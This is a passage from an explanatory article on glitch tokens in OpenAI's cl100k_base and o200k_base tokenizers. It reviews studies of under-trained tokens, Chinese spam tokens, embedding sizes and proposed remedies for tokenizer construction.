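| Li and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 | All | Fails to repeat, spell or measure it | 1,827 shared |

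Another result shows how broad Li and colleagues' definition is. The tokens GPT-4 had failed on made up 2.62% of the text in ShareGPT-90k, a large collection of chatbot conversations, and Li and colleagues concluded that glitch tokens are common in practice. But their list covers only about 2% or 3% of the vocabulary, so these tokens are roughly as common as the average token, which under-trained tokens could not be. The list does contain real under-trained tokens, such as " davidjl", which GPT-3.5-turbo repeated as "justice", but they must be mixed with many ordinary ones.

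Waligóra's 413 is therefore the better estimate of how many tokens seriously disrupted GPT-4. That is about 0.4% of the vocabulary, compared with the quarter of 1% that Rumbelow and Watkins judged "truly weird" in the older vocabulary. The tests differ too much to conclude that the problem had grown. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* (Watkins and Rumbelow, 2023) notes that "there are degrees of glitchiness", so no exact total exists.

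### A glitch token inside a program

Few people would type these strings into a chat, but programmers might paste them in with their code. Waligóra tested this with a short C program containing a function named "atrigesimal", which prints whatever number it receives. The name is token number 43,587 and apparently a fragment of " Hexatrigesimal" from Fell's list. The program calls the function with 42, and Waligóra asked GPT-4 what the program would print.

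GPT-4 correctly answered 42, but in the same reply it called the function "webElementX", "/Subthreshold", "richTextPanel", "VisualStyleBackColor" and "stabilstate", and never by its real name, atrigesimal. It also suggested that the code was obfuscated and offered a corrected version with the function renamed "stabilstate". Using that version in a larger program would have broken every other call to atrigesimal. "richTextPanel" is also on Fell's list of unspeakable tokens, so GPT-4 may have been confusing under-trained tokens with one another.

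Waligóra's workaround was to put a space before the glitch token. The tokenizer splits " atrigesimal" into three ordinary tokens, and the anomaly disappears. For " davidjl", the fix is to remove the space, because only the version with a space is faulty. Neither change works for every token, because adding a space before "$PostalCodesNL" only exposes "PostalCodesNL". An application could replace known glitch tokens in its input, but its developer would need a list of them and a safe alternative for each.

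### Are these models still available?

OpenAI no longer offers the models in these tests. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI shut down gpt-4-1106-preview, the version Waligóra tested, on 26 March 2026, and scheduled the remaining GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 models for shutdown in its developer service on 28 September or 23 October. By November, it had removed them from its list of upcoming shutdowns. But the Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and StableLM2 models were released for download, so existing copies still contain the tokens they inherited from cl100k_base.

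## Did the next tokenizer, o200k_base, end the problem?

o200k_base did not end the problem. OpenAI introduced it with GPT-4o in May 2024, and the strings that had caused problems in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 largely stopped doing so. But the new vocabulary had its own glitch tokens, many of them Chinese advertisements for gambling and pornography. OpenAI kept the vocabulary for GPT-5 and probably for GPT-6.

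### New faults for old

According to *tiktoken 3.5.1*, o200k_base has 199,998 ordinary tokens and two control tokens, about twice as many as cl100k_base. In Land and Bartolo's test, faulty cl100k_base strings caused failures in every older OpenAI model, but they report no such failures for GPT-4o. They don't say whether " ForCanBeConverted" and " davidjl" are still single tokens. GPT-4o may be able to copy such strings because the new tokenizer splits them or because the tokens appeared more often in training.

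They also found new faulty tokens in GPT-4o. One was a single character that seemed to make the model end its text. Others, such as " 天天中彩票APP" (roughly "win the lottery every day app"), came from advertisements.

Lennart Finke collected more examples in a study of the vocabulary published in September 2025. Many have similar origins to the older glitch tokens. "CHKERRQ" comes from the name of a function in C code. GPT-4o-mini could not spell it, and when Finke asked for a poem using the word, the model wrote about "terminate" instead. "CHANTABILITY" is a fragment of "MERCHANTABILITY", a word that many software licences print in capitals, and GPT-4o spelled it "Chanceability". The Japanese phrase "風吹けば名無し" was the default username on baseball boards of the forum 2channel, so it would have appeared on many posts, much as TheNitromeFan's name did on r/counting.

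### The Chinese advertisements

*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest count of the advertisements. Six experts labelled every o200k_base token with more than two Chinese characters, over 1,600 in all, and judged 773 (46.6%) to be "polluted". Of these, 459 concern online gambling and 219 are adult content. The rest come from video sites and unofficial game servers, or are odd phrases such as "leave something for the master".

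The definition of "polluted" covers anything "undesirable, uncommon, or useless". A polluted token isn't necessarily faulty, since the definition includes harmless phrases such as "watch online", which a model might handle well.

Whole Chinese slogans can become single tokens because Chinese has no spaces between words. The tokenizer splits text at spaces before merging, so a Chinese slogan, unlike an English one, can stay in one piece, and BPE will merge all of it if it recurs often enough.

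Zhang and colleagues found no polluted tokens in cl100k_base and suggest that OpenAI may have used cleaner text for it. A simpler explanation is that cl100k_base has hardly any long Chinese tokens. Even Llama 3's vocabulary, which extends cl100k_base, has only about 104 by their figures. But a large Chinese vocabulary doesn't have to be full of spam. DeepSeek's has about 10,000 long Chinese tokens, and Zhang and colleagues' automatic detector flagged 17 of them.

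They then tested whether the models could handle the polluted tokens. In one prompt, they asked a model to repeat a token, and only an exact match counted as correct. In another, they asked for an explanation of the token, which a DeepSeek model graded. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | Repeats normal tokens | Repeats polluted tokens | Explains normal tokens | Explains polluted tokens |
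|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 100.0 | 100.0 | 86.1 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4o | 96.0 | 54.2 | 88.0 | 43.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.0 | 35.4 | 84.8 | 31.2 |
| o4-mini | 92.6 | 36.8 | 91.4 | 39.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 97.1 | 60.3 | 81.8 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.7 | 51.7 | 90.2 | 46.2 |

GPT-4-turbo is the useful comparison because it still used cl100k_base, which split the same phrases into several shorter tokens. It repeated all of them. It scored lower at explaining them, which suggests that some are obscure however they are tokenized, but the newer models did far worse. GPT-4.1, a later model than GPT-4o, was no better than GPT-4o at repeating them.

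When the newer models failed, they tended to produce other polluted tokens. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the text used in the first stage of training contained the spam, with its phrases next to one another, but that the text used in later stages did not. In a public collection of web text, they found a Chinese news page with ordinary articles in the middle and spam at the top and bottom, including one gambling phrase that appeared 67 times. This is a plausible account of how the tokens became associated, though nobody outside OpenAI can check it against GPT-4o's training data.

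### How much spam was there?

Token numbers roughly follow frequency, so Zhang and colleagues fit a curve relating the two in public text collections. They applied it to token 185,946, the Chinese name of a Japanese pornographic actress, and estimated that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. To check the estimate, they mixed such pages into a public collection at that rate and built a new tokenizer from it. The name became token 181,497, close to its number in o200k_base.

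The check helps estimate what was in the tokenizer's sample, but not how much of this material OpenAI used to train GPT-4o. If the accepted explanation of glitch tokens is right, the sample and the training data differed most in how often they contained this kind of string.

Their most striking comparison is also doubtful. They report that the name appeared about 2.6 times as often as "您好", a polite "hello", which is token 188,633. The two token numbers differ by less than 2%, so the curve should give the strings nearly the same frequency. But the formula they cite also multiplies each frequency by the length of the string, and the name has five characters while the greeting has two, which accounts for almost all of the difference.

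### Finke's search through gpt-oss

OpenAI has not released the embeddings of GPT-4o or GPT-5, but in August 2025 it released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. Their tokenizer, o200k_harmony, has the same merges as o200k_base and differs only in its control tokens, according to docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.2.0* (2026). Finke could therefore look for suspicious embeddings in gpt-oss and try the same tokens on GPT-5, much as Land and Bartolo had used other companies' models to find candidates for GPT-4.

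One of the tokens was "ауааԥсыра", which means "population" in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus. When Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat it, the model replied "ആളുകൾ", which means "people" in Malayalam, a language of southern India. The meanings are close, so GPT-5 had probably learned roughly what the token meant but not how to write it. GPT-4 had the opposite problem with " davidjl", which it could write but not read.

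For a broader test, Finke took about 50 Chinese tokens with the largest embeddings in gpt-oss. Five models had to translate each one into English and name its language, four times per token. Claude 4, an Anthropic model that served as the control, always answered correctly. The published results cover 49 entries, and adding them up gives these totals:

| Model | Right all 4 times | Right 2 or 3 times | Right once | Never right |
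|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18 | 10 | 2 | 19 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4 | 6 | 7 | 32 |
| GPT-5 nano | 8 | 10 | 3 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12 | 13 | 6 | 18 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 6 | 7 | 26 |

All five models understood the name of a Chinese military website on every attempt, and all five failed every attempt at eleven other entries. The smaller gpt-oss-20b did better than gpt-oss-120b, so size did not reliably help. Because Finke chose the tokens for their unusual embeddings, the results can't show what share of all Chinese tokens GPT-5 misreads.

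Finke was mainly interested in the tokens the models did understand. If GPT-5 can translate a phrase it receives as a single token, it must have learned the meaning somewhere, so the phrase was probably in its training text. Finke concluded that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on phrases from adult websites.

The training text may not have included the websites themselves. Finke noticed that the phrases the models recognised tended to get more search results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Some GitHub projects are spam, and others are lists of words for moderators to block, so a model could learn an obscene phrase from one of these lists. The rank correlation between GitHub results and correct answers was a moderate 0.448, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match in order. Finke acknowledged that a phrase with many results on GitHub may simply be common across the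 internet.

### Why are the suspect embeddings so large?

Land and Bartolo searched for small embeddings, which usually indicate that a token is under-trained. Finke found about 936 tokens in gpt-oss with very small embeddings, of length around 2. Nearly all were reserved control tokens or bytes that never occur in valid text.

The tokens for Chinese advertisements had larger embeddings than normal, with lengths of about 195 to 212. This is not far below the largest English embeddings, such as " accordingly" (246.7) and " code" (243.7). Some Abkhaz, Armenian and Thai tokens also had unusually large embeddings. A search limited to the smallest embeddings would have missed all of these tokens.

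These embeddings are also far from the centre of all the embeddings, unlike those of many glitch tokens in GPT-J, and they point in more similar directions than ordinary embeddings do.

If these tokens had never appeared in training, weight decay should have shrunk them like the reserved ones. The simplest explanation for why it didn't is that they appeared at least occasionally. That would fit Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that the spam was present only in the first stage of training. It would also weaken Finke's inference that the phrases the models failed to recognise were probably missing from the training data. The phrases may have been there too rarely, or in text too repetitive, for the models to learn what they meant.

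Neither idea explains why the embeddings became so large. A reader of Finke's study objected that many things affect an embedding's size and that only controlled training experiments could separate their effects. The weight decay argument also depends on how OpenAI applied weight decay and whether gpt-oss uses separate input and output embeddings. Size was still a good way to find candidate glitch tokens, since GPT-5 failed on many of them, but it doesn't measure how often a token appeared in training.

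### Which tokenizer do GPT-5 and GPT-6 use?

OpenAI's tokenizer library lists models and their vocabularies. The copy in openSUSE's *File tiktoken-0.12.0.obscpio of Package python-tiktoken* assigns o200k_base to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the reasoning models o1, o3 and o4-mini. An independent library, docs.rs' *tiktoken-rs 0.11.0*, lists o200k_base for the whole "GPT-5 series" and includes models up to GPT-5.4.

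OpenAI had not confirmed which tokenizer GPT-6 uses when Willison looked into it in 2026. He cites an experiment in which William Liu compared token counts for 31 texts across seven models from the GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 generations. The total was 44,794 tokens for every model, and the counts matched on each text. A new vocabulary would almost certainly have changed the count for at least one text, so GPT-6 very probably uses the same vocabulary as the earlier models.

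In *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* (2026), Willison reports that the same prompt was 16 tokens for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Luna but 26 for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. This seems to suggest that the models use different tokenizers, but all four had the same token counts for Liu's texts. The extra ten tokens may be hidden text that OpenAI adds around the prompt.

GPT-6 may not fail on the same tokens, even though it shares the vocabulary, because OpenAI could have trained it on text that contains them. But the earlier models give little reason to expect an improvement, since GPT-4.1 was no better than GPT-4o and GPT-5 still failed on many of Finke's tokens.

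### Why the fault keeps coming back

OpenAI has now built three main vocabularies, and each has contained tokens that its models barely learned. The most important cause is probably that developers choose the text used to build the tokenizer separately from the text used to train the model. Land and Bartolo's results for two models support this. GPT-NeoX 20B is an open model whose developers used the same collection of text for both, and only 10 of its 993 candidate tokens were under-trained. OLMo uses nearly the same tokenizer, but its developers trained it on different text, and about 175 of its candidates were under-trained. The models differ in other ways too, but the gap is large.

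Land and Bartolo therefore advise developers to build the tokenizer from text that represents the model's training text, and to process both the same way. For o200k_base, that would have meant removing Chinese spam before building the vocabulary, not only before training the model.

Training the tokenizer and the model on the same text doesn't remove every fault. The few failures in GPT-NeoX include "FFIRMED" and " affidav", which look like pieces left over from merging "AFFIRMED" and "affidavit". One proposed remedy, BPE-dropout, randomly skips some merges during training so the model sees the fragments more often. Land and Bartolo note that nobody has properly compared such techniques on leading models.

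BPE also counts every occurrence equally, regardless of its source. The gambling phrase that appears 67 times on one news page counts as much as a word that appears once on each of 67 pages. Land and Bartolo suggest exploring a limit on how much a single document can contribute. With a limit of one, the page would add 1 to the phrase's count instead of 67. This would help less against spam that advertisers copy across thousands of sites.

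Replacing a vocabulary after training models on it is expensive because the company must train a new model or heavily retrain an existing one. It can also change what customers pay, because AI companies charge by the token. When Anthropic changed its tokenizer for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Willison found that one long prompt took 1.46 times as many tokens as before, at the same price per token. OpenAI would have to weigh such costs against a fault that most users never encounter.

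A smaller repair might be possible. Finke recommends leaving uncommon strings out of vocabularies and thinks a fix could make OpenAI's models slightly cheaper to run. If OpenAI deleted the merges that create the gambling slogans, many of the remaining pieces would be ordinary Chinese words, and GPT-4-turbo's perfect score suggests that a model can repeat the slogans when they are split this way. But OpenAI would also have to remove the fragments, such as the three shorter pieces of the actress's name that are in the vocabulary.

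These tokens are easiest to catch before the main training run. Land and Bartolo recommend first training a small model and checking it for under-trained tokens, while the developer can still change the vocabulary. The check should include asking the model to repeat the tokens, because a search for small embeddings would have missed the advertisement tokens in gpt-oss.
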